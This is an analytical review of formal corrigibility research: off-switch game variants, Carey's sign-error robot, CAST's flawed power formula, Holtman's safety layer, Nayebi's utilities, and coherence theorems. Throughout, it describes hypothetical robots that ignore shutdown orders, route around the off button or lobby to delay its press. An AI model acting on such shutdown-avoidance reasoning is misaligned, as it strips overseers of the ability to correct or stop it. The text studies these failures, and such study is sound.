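A confident robot defers only if the human's answers are almost always right. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines a robot assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception, that value falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.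 This model is harsher than the 2016 one because Alice is as likely to be wrong about a terrible hotel as about a mediocre one.

The example also shows a gap in the explanation of the original result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. But that theorem is about an agent that learns something and then chooses freely, whereas a robot that defers gives up the choice. The theorem therefore gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, but not to obey her. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

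The theorem that gives the machine a reason to listen assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine might doubt that it will always update correctly. Neth argues that any such doubt can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations. These situations need not be common.

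Neth's more serious objection is that uncertainty may not achieve its purpose in the game, which was to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If people can make mistakes, whether the robot defers depends on its *prior*, its initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard to specify.

### A sign error in the reward function

The designers might also make a mistake in the robot itself, as in a game that Carey (2017) constructed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which only the human knows. The robot can follow a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ (either 2 or −50) or a safe plan worth 1, and the human recommends one of them. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky plan at 2 + 52θ (either 2 or 54).

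The faulty robot always takes the risky plan, because it expects more than 1 from that plan whatever θ is. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ = 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if the human got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

In the first of Carey's four scenarios, the human can tell the robot to shut down after it has started on the risky plan, and the robot decides whether to comply. The faulty robot believes that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. It also knows that the human gives a random order less than 1% of the time. Given its beliefs about the rewards, it concludes that any order to shut down must be random. It therefore continues, and the human still loses on average.

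The sign error is more harmful than many other mistakes would be. In the one-round game, a robot that badly misjudges the odds of an action being good still waits for the human, as long as it trusts the human's decision and gives some probability to the action being bad. The sign error removes that possibility from the robot's beliefs, and no order from the human can restore it.

The result changes if the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This strategy yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

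In the other three scenarios, the robot is hard-coded in this way but can take a route on which the human has no chance to shut it down. A faulty robot takes that route. If the designers add a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot shuts down, and the human gets nothing. If they compensate the robot through a simple form of utility indifference, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button when doing so would leave it slightly better off, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts. Together, the scenarios violate the first four requirements that Soares and colleagues set in 2015.

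A trial period may not reveal the fault either. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot first follow human orders for a while, and act on its own judgement only if its model predicts those orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect during the trial, but afterwards it performs the bad one every time.

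Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify rather than on every part of the robot being correct. The module must be able to override the robot's actions. The robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the designers got the reward function, the prior or the list of actions wrong. Carey thinks such a system could be described within CIRL, but the paper doesn't construct one.

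Adam Gleave, who has studied the same game, objects that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is true, but people usually want a shutdown button because something else may have gone wrong, so it seems fair to ask for one that still works after an ordinary programming mistake.

### Learning enough to stop asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified another limitation, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in their game. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, read the human's diary and then decide. If the diary reveals U, the robot earns the same 6 as it would by waiting, and it does better than by waiting if the human sometimes makes mistakes.

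This does no harm if the robot understands the diary. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the "problem of fully updated deference", concerns a robot that learns everything it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. While the AI doesn't know the colour, it seems to have a reason to let humans switch it off and pursue their own preferences, which would probably include plenty of that colour, but it can do better by asking them. Once people say "red", it no longer has a reason to defer to them and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about human preferences, but none of the possibilities it considered was correct.

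Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied that this requires a prior that gives zero probability to every human preference except wanting paperclips. He added that an AI with a very slightly wrong goal would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop asking while still uncertain, as long as it expects no more evidence worth collecting, and that if it can foresee that point, it already has a reason to resist shutdown. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would end far from human values.

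Astral Codex Ten suggests that the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence can correct. Carey's sign error shows that this is possible, and in that case uncertainty about θ doesn't help. The exchange leaves open how likely it is in a carefully designed system. Designers can make the problem rarer by having the AI consider many different models, but they can't easily check that the right one is among them.

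### Changing one assumption at a time

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, tested the result more systematically. They changed one assumption at a time, looked for a simple case in which the robot stops deferring, and then for a small change to the game that would restore deference.

One assumption is that the off-switch game lasts one round. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds, and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game the robot would obey, because it would have nothing to gain by staying on. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip the bad action, stay on and propose the good one.

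The robot is disobeying, but the human could not reject the action without also ordering a shutdown. Freedman and Gleave therefore add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action and leaves the robot on. A rational human now orders a shutdown only if the robot has nothing useful left to do, so the robot no longer gains by ignoring the order.

The next variation drops the assumption that the human is rational. In a longer game, the human may have to judge plans with many steps, and people make more mistakes about long plans than about single actions. A robot that knows this will sometimes overrule the human. The proposed remedy is to approve only plans in which the robot asks about one small action at a time. But small actions aren't always easy to judge. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of asking people to approve the individual bits that an AI sends over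 the internet.

The last assumption was that asking for feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. If a question reduces it by c in the earlier example, waiting yields 6 − c, and the robot acts without asking once c exceeds 4. An assistant that asked permission before picking up every mug would be very safe but nearly useless, so people would probably want it to skip some questions. The remedy for human error makes this problem worse because it requires a question at every step. Checking each assumption separately could easily miss this interaction.

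The method can only test assumptions that somebody has thought to list. The same commenter considered *misspecification*, a mismatch between the robot's model and the truth, more important than irrationality and would have concentrated on it. A robot can cope with an irrational human if it knows exactly how the human is irrational, but it can't correct for an error in its model that it doesn't know about.

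### A human who sees less than the robot

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep a rational human, a shared goal, a single round and free feedback. In their example, an AI writes code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, while the AI knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

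| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which kind of code it has written. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The overall average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible. So even with a perfectly rational human, the best policy sometimes has the AI act without asking.

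The paper proves that if the AI knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, some optimal policy has the AI always ask. If instead the human knows nothing useful that the AI doesn't, some optimal policy has the AI never ask. Telling the human more can make the AI ask less. In a second example, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the human can see only the first digit, the AI does best to ask about both kinds of code, for an average payoff of 1. When the human can see the full number, the AI does best to run one kind without asking, for an average payoff of 4/3.

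Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less often, and so can letting it send the human more messages. But if it can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is optimal again. (For games of several rounds with incomplete information, Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a different design with five separate utility functions.)

These results refute the claim that a helpful AI always defers to a rational human. They don't show that failing to defer is dangerous, since in each example the human is better off on average when the AI doesn't defer. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, so avoiding shutdown to increase the payoff could still be a concern. They also leave open how often such situations arise outside purpose-built examples.

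### Two robots

An AI system that defers to its human when no other system is active may stop deferring when another one is. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If one system is off, the other earns 5 by waiting for its human and 4 by acting, so it waits. If both wait, each earns 6. But if one system expects the other to act, it earns 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so it acts. Both waiting and both acting are therefore stable, since neither system gains by changing its choice alone, but each earns only 3 when both act.

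The two systems have different goals, so this example also drops the shared goal of the original game. Agrawal and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. In their formal model, everyone shares the same true payoff, but the robots may have different beliefs about it. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, robots that defer on their own also defer together, but a small bonus for combining the actions can change this. When σ and β both equal 1, a robot's threshold is 0.5, so it asks about an action it expects to be worth 0.4. If the other robot is bound to act, and the two actions together bring an extra 0.15, the first robot's action adds 0.55, so it acts without asking.

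This failure again depends on human error. As β approaches 0, the human becomes perfectly rational and the threshold σ²/2β grows without limit, so a small bonus no longer makes a difference.

### Where the conditions went missing

Gleave defends the 2016 result by saying that, as far as Gleave knew, its authors never believed CIRL would make a robot corrigible under the assumptions Carey introduced. The paper supports this. Its first theorem assumes that the human is rational, a section deals with human error, and the conclusion leaves misspecification, repeated play and other sources of information to future work.

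People often omit the conditions when they summarise the result. In the 2022 exchange, Russell wrote that the AI will propose its action, whatever it is, unless it already knows what the human will decide. The paper's own example of a toddler in a self-driving car is a counterexample, because the car doesn't know whether the child would press the switch and still shouldn't ask. Russell's summary is therefore wrong mainly because it omits a condition. The mathematical model assumes a rational and fully informed human, a single round, free feedback, and a robot with correct beliefs about U, and each counterexample removes one or more of these assumptions. Going further and treating the theorem as a substitute for a working shutdown button would be an unsupported interpretation, and Carey warns against it.

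Freedman and Gleave also argue that robots which fail the strict test may still behave cautiously. In their examples, a disobedient robot usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and trying to define how much is enough. The robot in the 100-round game fits this description because it stays on but drops the bad action. It can do so because it understands what the refusal means, whereas Carey's faulty robot treats the shutdown order as a mistake and continues with a plan that leaves the human 50 worse off.

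## Formulas proposed as measures or guarantees of corrigibility

In the off-switch game, a robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Other theorists have tried to write corrigibility into the agent's objective, either as a quantity to maximise or as a set of extra rewards and penalties. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a formula for such a quantity in June 2024 but withdrew it 17 months later, after realising that an AI could get the highest score by ruining the world.

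### Power as a difference between two averages

Harms (2024), in *CAST*, argues that developers should aim to make an AI corrigible and give it no other ultimate goal. The name is short for "corrigibility as singular target". Harms regards corrigibility as one simple property behind obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down, and thought an AI might come close to it by maximising the power of the person it serves. The formula for that power is

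E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

The calculation uses two sets of values, v and v′, drawn independently from a fixed distribution of values that people might have. The person's real values are v′, but v is used to score the outcomes in both averages. In the first average, the person acts as someone with values v would, and the outcome is d. In the second, the person acts on their real values, and the outcome is d′. Harms included the second average so that people's power is zero when their actions make no difference, since the two averages are then equal.

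Now suppose that an action reveals exactly which values lie behind it, and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Its policy is then a function f of the person's real values and the values that their action expresses, in that order. The formula becomes

E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

Harms reasoned that the AI would do well on the first part by serving the expressed values. The second part counts against the AI, but the AI has no information about v in that part, so it cannot aim for an outcome that is bad by v in particular. Neglecting the expressed values might also make it do worse on the first part. The AI would therefore serve the values people expressed through their actions, even if it already knew what they wanted.

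The mistake is to overlook that the AI can compare its two inputs, the expressed values and the real ones. It can serve the expressed values when the two differ and cause ruin when they match. Suppose two sets of values are equally likely. Under each set, serving that set is worth 1, serving the other is worth 0, and ruin is worth −100.

| | Obedient policy | Ruinous policy |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
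| v and v′ differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| Average | 0.5 | 50.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, the two parts cancel whatever the AI does, so ruin doesn't lower its score. When they differ, the minus sign turns the ruin in the second part into a gain of 100. But the first part describes an imaginary case in which a person acts on values they don't have. Real people's actions mostly match their values, so in deployment the AI causes ruin. The score even rises as the ruin gets worse. If ruin were worth −1,000, the policy would score 500.5.

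### The attempted repairs

The obvious fix is to drop the second average. The obedient policy then scores 1 and the ruinous policy scores −49.5. Harms still worried that if a person's instructions are ambiguous and the AI should gather power under most sets of values, it might do so until the person made their wishes clear.

Another repair keeps the second average but draws a third set of values to stand in for the person's real ones, so that actions and real values are unrelated in both averages. The obedient policy still scores 0.5, while the ruinous one drops to 0.25. But because the second average is subtracted, the formula can still reward an AI for serving people in whatever way is worst by everybody else's values. Suppose the AI can also choose an outcome worth 1 by the expressed values and −100 by the other set. If it always does, it scores 1 − (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100) = 50.5.

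Harms objected that this version was more complicated, kept the minus sign and didn't cleanly capture what power means. It also chooses a policy as if people's actions didn't depend on their values, and nobody can say how that policy would behave in a world where actions do depend on values. Harms kept the formula only as a warning. One reader suspects that someone could still fix it and wants someone to try.

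### 528 days

Harms posted the formula on 9 June 2024 and withdrew it on 19 November 2025. The error emerged while Harms worked through a toy problem at a reader's request. No other researcher who had read the work seems to have noticed it. Few people had checked the mathematics, and Harms knew of no colleague at MIRI who had examined it seriously. Even an admirer who thinks about *CAST* more than about all the other 2024 posts on the same forum combined had not paid much attention to the formula.

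Harms had called the original post "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility" and warned that the measure almost certainly missed what corrigibility means, but did not identify a specific step that might be wrong. Harms also said that the measure solved a toy shutdown problem better than any solution seen elsewhere. Arbital had already given a more specific warning, which was never to put a minus sign in front of a utility function. The second average breaks this rule.

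In reply to the retraction, the admirer said that current ways of training AI don't need such a formula. This seems right, since *CAST* proposes a target for training that developers could pursue with examples of corrigible behaviour. But without the formula, they would have no formal measure of whether they had succeeded.

### Close in behaviour, far apart in design

According to that argument, developers don't have to get corrigibility exactly right, because an almost corrigible AI would help them find and correct its remaining flaws. Successive versions would then move towards full corrigibility, like a ball rolling into a basin. Harms now thinks this "attractor basin" metaphor hides a difficulty, and credits the point to another researcher, Jeremy Gillen.

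The basin image assumes that small changes to a mind make small changes in how corrigible it is. Suppose that some neural networks can behave almost as a perfectly corrigible AI would, but none can be perfectly corrigible. Developers who had built the best such network would still have to build an entirely different kind of mind to reach perfect corrigibility. Small adjustments might be enough in reality, but that is an additional assumption. *CAST* also envisaged larger redesigns, any of which could knock the AI out of the basin.

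Developers may also correct every flaw they can see while hidden ones remain. A mechanic can stop an engine's grinding noise without fixing the fault behind it. The mechanic can find out by driving the car, but a failed test of a very powerful AI could be irreversible. The admirer answers that this is a problem with current training methods, not with the target, and that the basin still describes a weaker advantage. An almost corrigible AI probably does give its developers a better chance of noticing a mistake, but that is a much weaker property than a tendency to improve.

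Harms has raised related doubts about the "corrigibility transformation", someone else's mathematical proposal for making an existing agent vulnerable to shutdown. As Harms reads it, the new agent works out what the original agent would do and then does that with one bit changed. If the original agent were clever and suspected this, it could choose an action that would serve its own goals after the change. The proposal's defender replied that the new agent reasons for itself and knows it is corrigible. Harms answered that when an agent asks what a version of itself with another goal would do, it is in effect simulating that version. Harms also asked the defender to distinguish the narrow property of vulnerability to shutdown from corrigibility as a whole.

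### Holtman's safety layer

Two other researchers have proved theorems about narrower properties. Both use agents that maximise a single total, unlike proposals based on incomplete preferences, in which an agent need not rank every pair of options. The earlier work, Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), describes a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents.

Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car built before people press a stop button and −2 for each one built afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby them, people press the button after six steps. It can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the resources saved to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a safety layer, the agent lobbies people to press the button later.

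The safety layer pays the agent a correction when someone presses the button:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

Here x is the state of the world at that moment, V_N(x) is the reward the agent could still expect to receive under its normal rewards, and V_S(x) is what it can expect under the rewards that apply after a press. This is utility indifference with the compensating reward calculated at the time of the press, which prevents the agent from gaining by arranging a press after bad luck. In Holtman's simulations, the agent no longer lobbies.

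The theorem says that before a press, the agent acts exactly like one with only its normal rewards and a safety penalty described below. From the press onwards, it acts exactly like one with only the stop rewards. There are three conditions:

1. The agent's chosen action always leaves its reward function intact.
2. The rewards don't depend on which reward function the agent carries.
3. Nor does the way the rest of the world behaves. (An improved design in an appendix does without this condition.)

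The first condition excludes many cases. Holtman imagines an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, and a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. A penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function raises the number of cars needed to 5,006. However, an agent with such a penalty may devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and anyone who threatens to alter its rewards can extort cars from it. The abstract's restriction to "non-hostile universes" is therefore significant, because it is not unusual for somebody to be willing to pay to have a safety feature removed.

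The correction also doesn't remove other reasons to press or disable the button. If doing either raises that step's production by 1%, the agent will do it. Designers therefore have to make tampering leave the agent worse off. Holtman suggests making the agent stop unless it keeps receiving signed permission messages from a centre that people control.

Like earlier indifferent agents, this one ignores the approaching button press when it invests. It will halt production to improve the petrol line one step before the press makes the improvement useless, and it won't give up even one car to prevent the electric line from breaking down later. To fix this, Holtman deducts 10,000 points whenever the value still achievable under the stop rewards falls below a threshold. The agent then protects the electric line and is no longer indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable subagent for a second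 petrol line.

But the agent has no reason to make a subagent stoppable if that subagent makes only petrol engines, because the stop rewards count complete cars. Holtman discusses several remedies and then assumes that advanced agents will usually want subagents they can redirect, which is plausible but not proven. The introduction omits this condition when it says that the agents satisfy all five requirements of 2015, including the one about subagents, and this omission matters more than the one about the weasel.

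Nobody appears to have published a counterexample to the theorem itself. Two researchers objected online that the abstract's claims were too strong, one before reading the paper and the other after about six pages. The second researcher also asked how a real agent would tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman replied that the agent doesn't need to, because any press should stop it, and that the paper uses "corrigible" for an agent with its listed formal properties. His answer about the button is good, but by defining "corrigible" this way he concedes most of the objection to the abstract, since readers of an abstract about arbitrarily advanced agents are likely to assume the ordinary meaning. In the 2020 revision, Holtman mentions a later case of an agent that provably meets every listed requirement and is still less corrigible than one would like.

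### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi makes deference a reward in its own right. In a version of the off-switch game where human and AI see different things, the AI maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. It gets +1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. It loses up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works.
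3. It gets +1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. It loses up to 1 for side effects.
5. It gets between −B and B for its task.

By the first theorem, if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. For example, with weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and B = 1, an AI that waits gets at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and fails completely at its task. An AI that doesn't wait gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so an optimal policy waits.

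This proof doesn't depend on how rational or well informed the human is, which is an advantage over the original off-switch theorem. However, the AI waits even when waiting makes the human worse off. In the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues, an AI that always asks but can't explain what it has seen would lower the human's payoff by 0.75 on average.

The theorem's assumptions also remove much of the difficulty. The proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch, although an action the human approves might do so. It also assumes that some true message always reduces the measured side effects to zero. If every useful action has some side effect, such a message might not exist. Because the required weights make even the smallest measured effect outweigh the whole task, the AI might then prefer whichever true message led the human to refuse.

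A second theorem allows for utilities that the AI has learned imperfectly, but the error must be small in every possible situation. A sign error like the one in Carey's faulty robot far exceeds that limit. The requirement about subagents holds because, by the model's definition, any subagent the AI creates inherits all five utilities.

### Guarantees over many rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the result to many rounds, and its conditions are much harder to meet. The immediate benefit of each safe choice must exceed anything the AI could gain later by choosing otherwise. That limits the discount factor γ. The appendix puts the limit at 1/3 at best. It is actually lower, because raising the fourth weight forces the three larger ones up too. The relevant margin is always less than the fourth weight, α₄, while the largest possible reward per round is more than 4α₄. The theorem therefore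 needs

α₄ > 2 × 4α₄ × γ/(1 − γ),

which means that γ is below 1/9. Such an AI gives a reward two steps away barely 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But if the designers clip every reward to between −c and c, one safe choice can gain at most 2c, while the possible later loss is 2cγ/(1 − γ). Once γ reaches 1/2, the loss is at least as large as the gain. (The printed proof also contains a step that doesn't follow, where it multiplies the possible later loss by the probability of an unsafe choice. The step is easy to justify, because the two policies under comparison differ only when the AI makes such a choice.)

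The theorem also limits the chance that people gradually lose control, which the model represents by a meter running from 0 to 1. The probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds, the bound is 99.6%, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

The abstract also includes a guarantee of "net human benefit". Over many rounds, this guarantee applies only if g, the lowest expected task utility in any safe situation, is at least B, the highest possible task utility. Since g can't exceed B, the two would have to be equal. The permitted error is proportional to g − B, so it would be zero. The many-round guarantee therefore covers only an AI that makes no errors and whose task always goes as well as possible. The one-round version doesn't have this problem.

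Nayebi motivates the design with a separate proof that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in worlds where the agent can tamper with its own rewards, but the design's weighted sum of five utilities is still a single reward. In a workshop version published in February 2026, Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights keep the safety utilities dominant, which is true as long as the rewards stay within their stated bounds. The tampering action in the impossibility proof replaces every later reward with one more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and the third theorem assumes that this cannot happen.

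No one seems to have published a challenge to any of these theorems. The 2026 version makes a narrower claim than the 2025 version. The 2025 abstract claimed the "first implementable framework for corrigibility", while the 2026 abstract claims a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game". The 2026 discussion adds that this is not a turn-key solution for current language models. The 2026 version also adds a penalty for changes to the AI's own values and keeps the condition that g be at least B.

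## Coherence theorems and the assumption of complete preferences

Most formal work on shutdown models the agent as an expected utility maximiser. Researchers often defend this way of modelling advanced AI with a *coherence argument*, which has two premises:

1. An agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will, in some situations, pursue a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy in some way it cares about and better off in none.
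2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.

It follows that sufficiently advanced agents will maximise expected utility. People usually add that such agents tend to resist shutdown and gather power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He wrote that expected utility is "the only structure that has this great big family of discovered ..." behind it, and that if your behaviour doesn't fit it, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) collected more than a dozen such statements and argued that no theorem establishes the first premise. The dispute is mostly about *complete preferences*, which an agent has if, for any two options, it either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good.

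### What the cited theorems prove

The most familiar of these theorems is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles that give each outcome a probability. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
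- *Independence.* If X is better than Y, then a 30% chance of X with Z otherwise is better than a 30% chance of Y with Z otherwise. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- *Continuity.* If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

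X is at least as good as Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)].

There are no trades, rivals or losses in this. An agent that breaks an axiom isn't an expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't follow that the agent will ever lose anything. Thornley found that the other theorems also fall short of the first premise:

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences meet certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
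| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

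The complete class theorem comes closest, because it is about dominated policies. But it assumes complete preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

The usual way to fill the gap is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it could have had. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a penny for each improvement. Starting with C, it trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends up three pennies poorer. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a money pump for each of the four axioms. However, his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if the pump for completeness fails.

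### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference between options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone with a *preferential gap* between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still lack a preference when a dollar comes with the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so it is not a trivial assumption, even though an agent that faces two options has to do something.

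Let A+ be the egg with the dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. It holds A+ and can trade it for B, then B for A. Neither trade goes against its preferences, so it may make both and lose a dollar for nothing. An agent with complete preferences is safe from this. If it found B exactly as good as A, for example, it would prefer A+ to B and refuse the first trade.

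Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took B, and A is worse than A+, so it now keeps B. It ends up with an album instead of an egg and a dollar, which is not a loss by its own preferences. Its preferences also remain incomplete, so in a new choice between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, it can still take either.

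The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If Z were even worse than Y, the rule would make the agent choose the worse option. But by transitivity Z would also be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned down X.

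Gustafsson gives a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences seem to force it to take the loss. The argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley replies that even if this is a principle of rationality, an AI could still take into account the options it turned down.

A reader found a counterexample to the rule as first stated. In it, an agent passes up X for a gamble that is better on average, and the gamble goes badly. The agent is then offered something slightly worse than X but much better than what it now has, and the rule absurdly forbids the swap. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

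Thornley's rule, as worded, also doesn't stop an agent from keeping A when it could trade A for B and then B for A+, because the agent hasn't yet turned anything down when it decides to keep A. Thornley raises this same problem as an objection to John Wentworth's earlier suggestion that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for things it strictly prefers.

Sami Petersen's formal treatment of incomplete preferences, also from 2023, closes this gap by comparing whole plans from the start. The agent rules out every plan with a worse result than another available plan and chooses freely among the rest. Here it rules out keeping A, which leaves B and A+. In the original example it rules out the double trade, which leaves the same two. An agent that chooses this way among plans it can foresee never pursues a dominated strategy, even if its preferences are incomplete.

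### Behaviour that always maximises something

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had already objected to a different step in the argument, from the claim that an agent maximises expected utility to the claim that it is dangerous. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) explains the objection and answers it. Shah argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the floor twitching maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So knowing that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour, and can't by itself imply that the agent is dangerous.

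Grace replies that an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An observer can always invent preferences that would justify an agent's behaviour, but what the agent actually wants also matters. For example, an AI assistant might agree to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accept $1 off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes that its user can't attend. Some utility function favours this outcome. But if the assistant cares about the user's money and access to the gym, it has a reason to make its preferences more consistent, and so do its developers. A more consistent competitor would also have an advantage. Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, but doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of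 years of evolution have not made humans consistent.

This seems right about the gym, but the pressure comes from waste, which a preferential gap need not cause. Grace also describes a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls. Grace expects it to settle on a fixed price, such as twelve. Without one, it could buy a red ball for fifteen and sell it for ten. But Thornley's rule also prevents that loss, while letting the creature keep its range of prices. The rule forbids the sale because ten blue balls are worse than the fifteen the creature gave up.

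### Replies to Thornley

Many readers objected to the title. One compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the conditions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Another gave a small coherence theorem. Suppose that for any two worlds, there is an amount an agent would pay to move from one to the other (negative if it demands payment), and that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to move from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, it must demand payment to move from w₃ back to w₁, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money.

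This is a real theorem about exploitation, but it assumes completeness where few readers would look for it, in the function P, which gives a price for every pair of worlds.

The critics argued, correctly, that all theorems have conditions and that no summary in English can list them all. Thornley's title does also depend on a narrow definition, under which a coherence theorem must establish the first premise without assuming completeness. But summaries should include the conditions on which the practical conclusion depends. Those that omit completeness leave out such a condition, because if an agent can violate it without losing anything, the argument that advanced agents must maximise expected utility fails.

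Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in the comments. He said that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump. He didn't expect the agent to object, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule would. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of something incoherent that still isn't dominated, and compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which loses nothing because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. The owner of the egg is a better example, since it wants things and acts to get them. Yudkowsky added that an agent is also dominated if it forgoes free money, but nobody in the discussion showed how this agent would be forced to forgo any.

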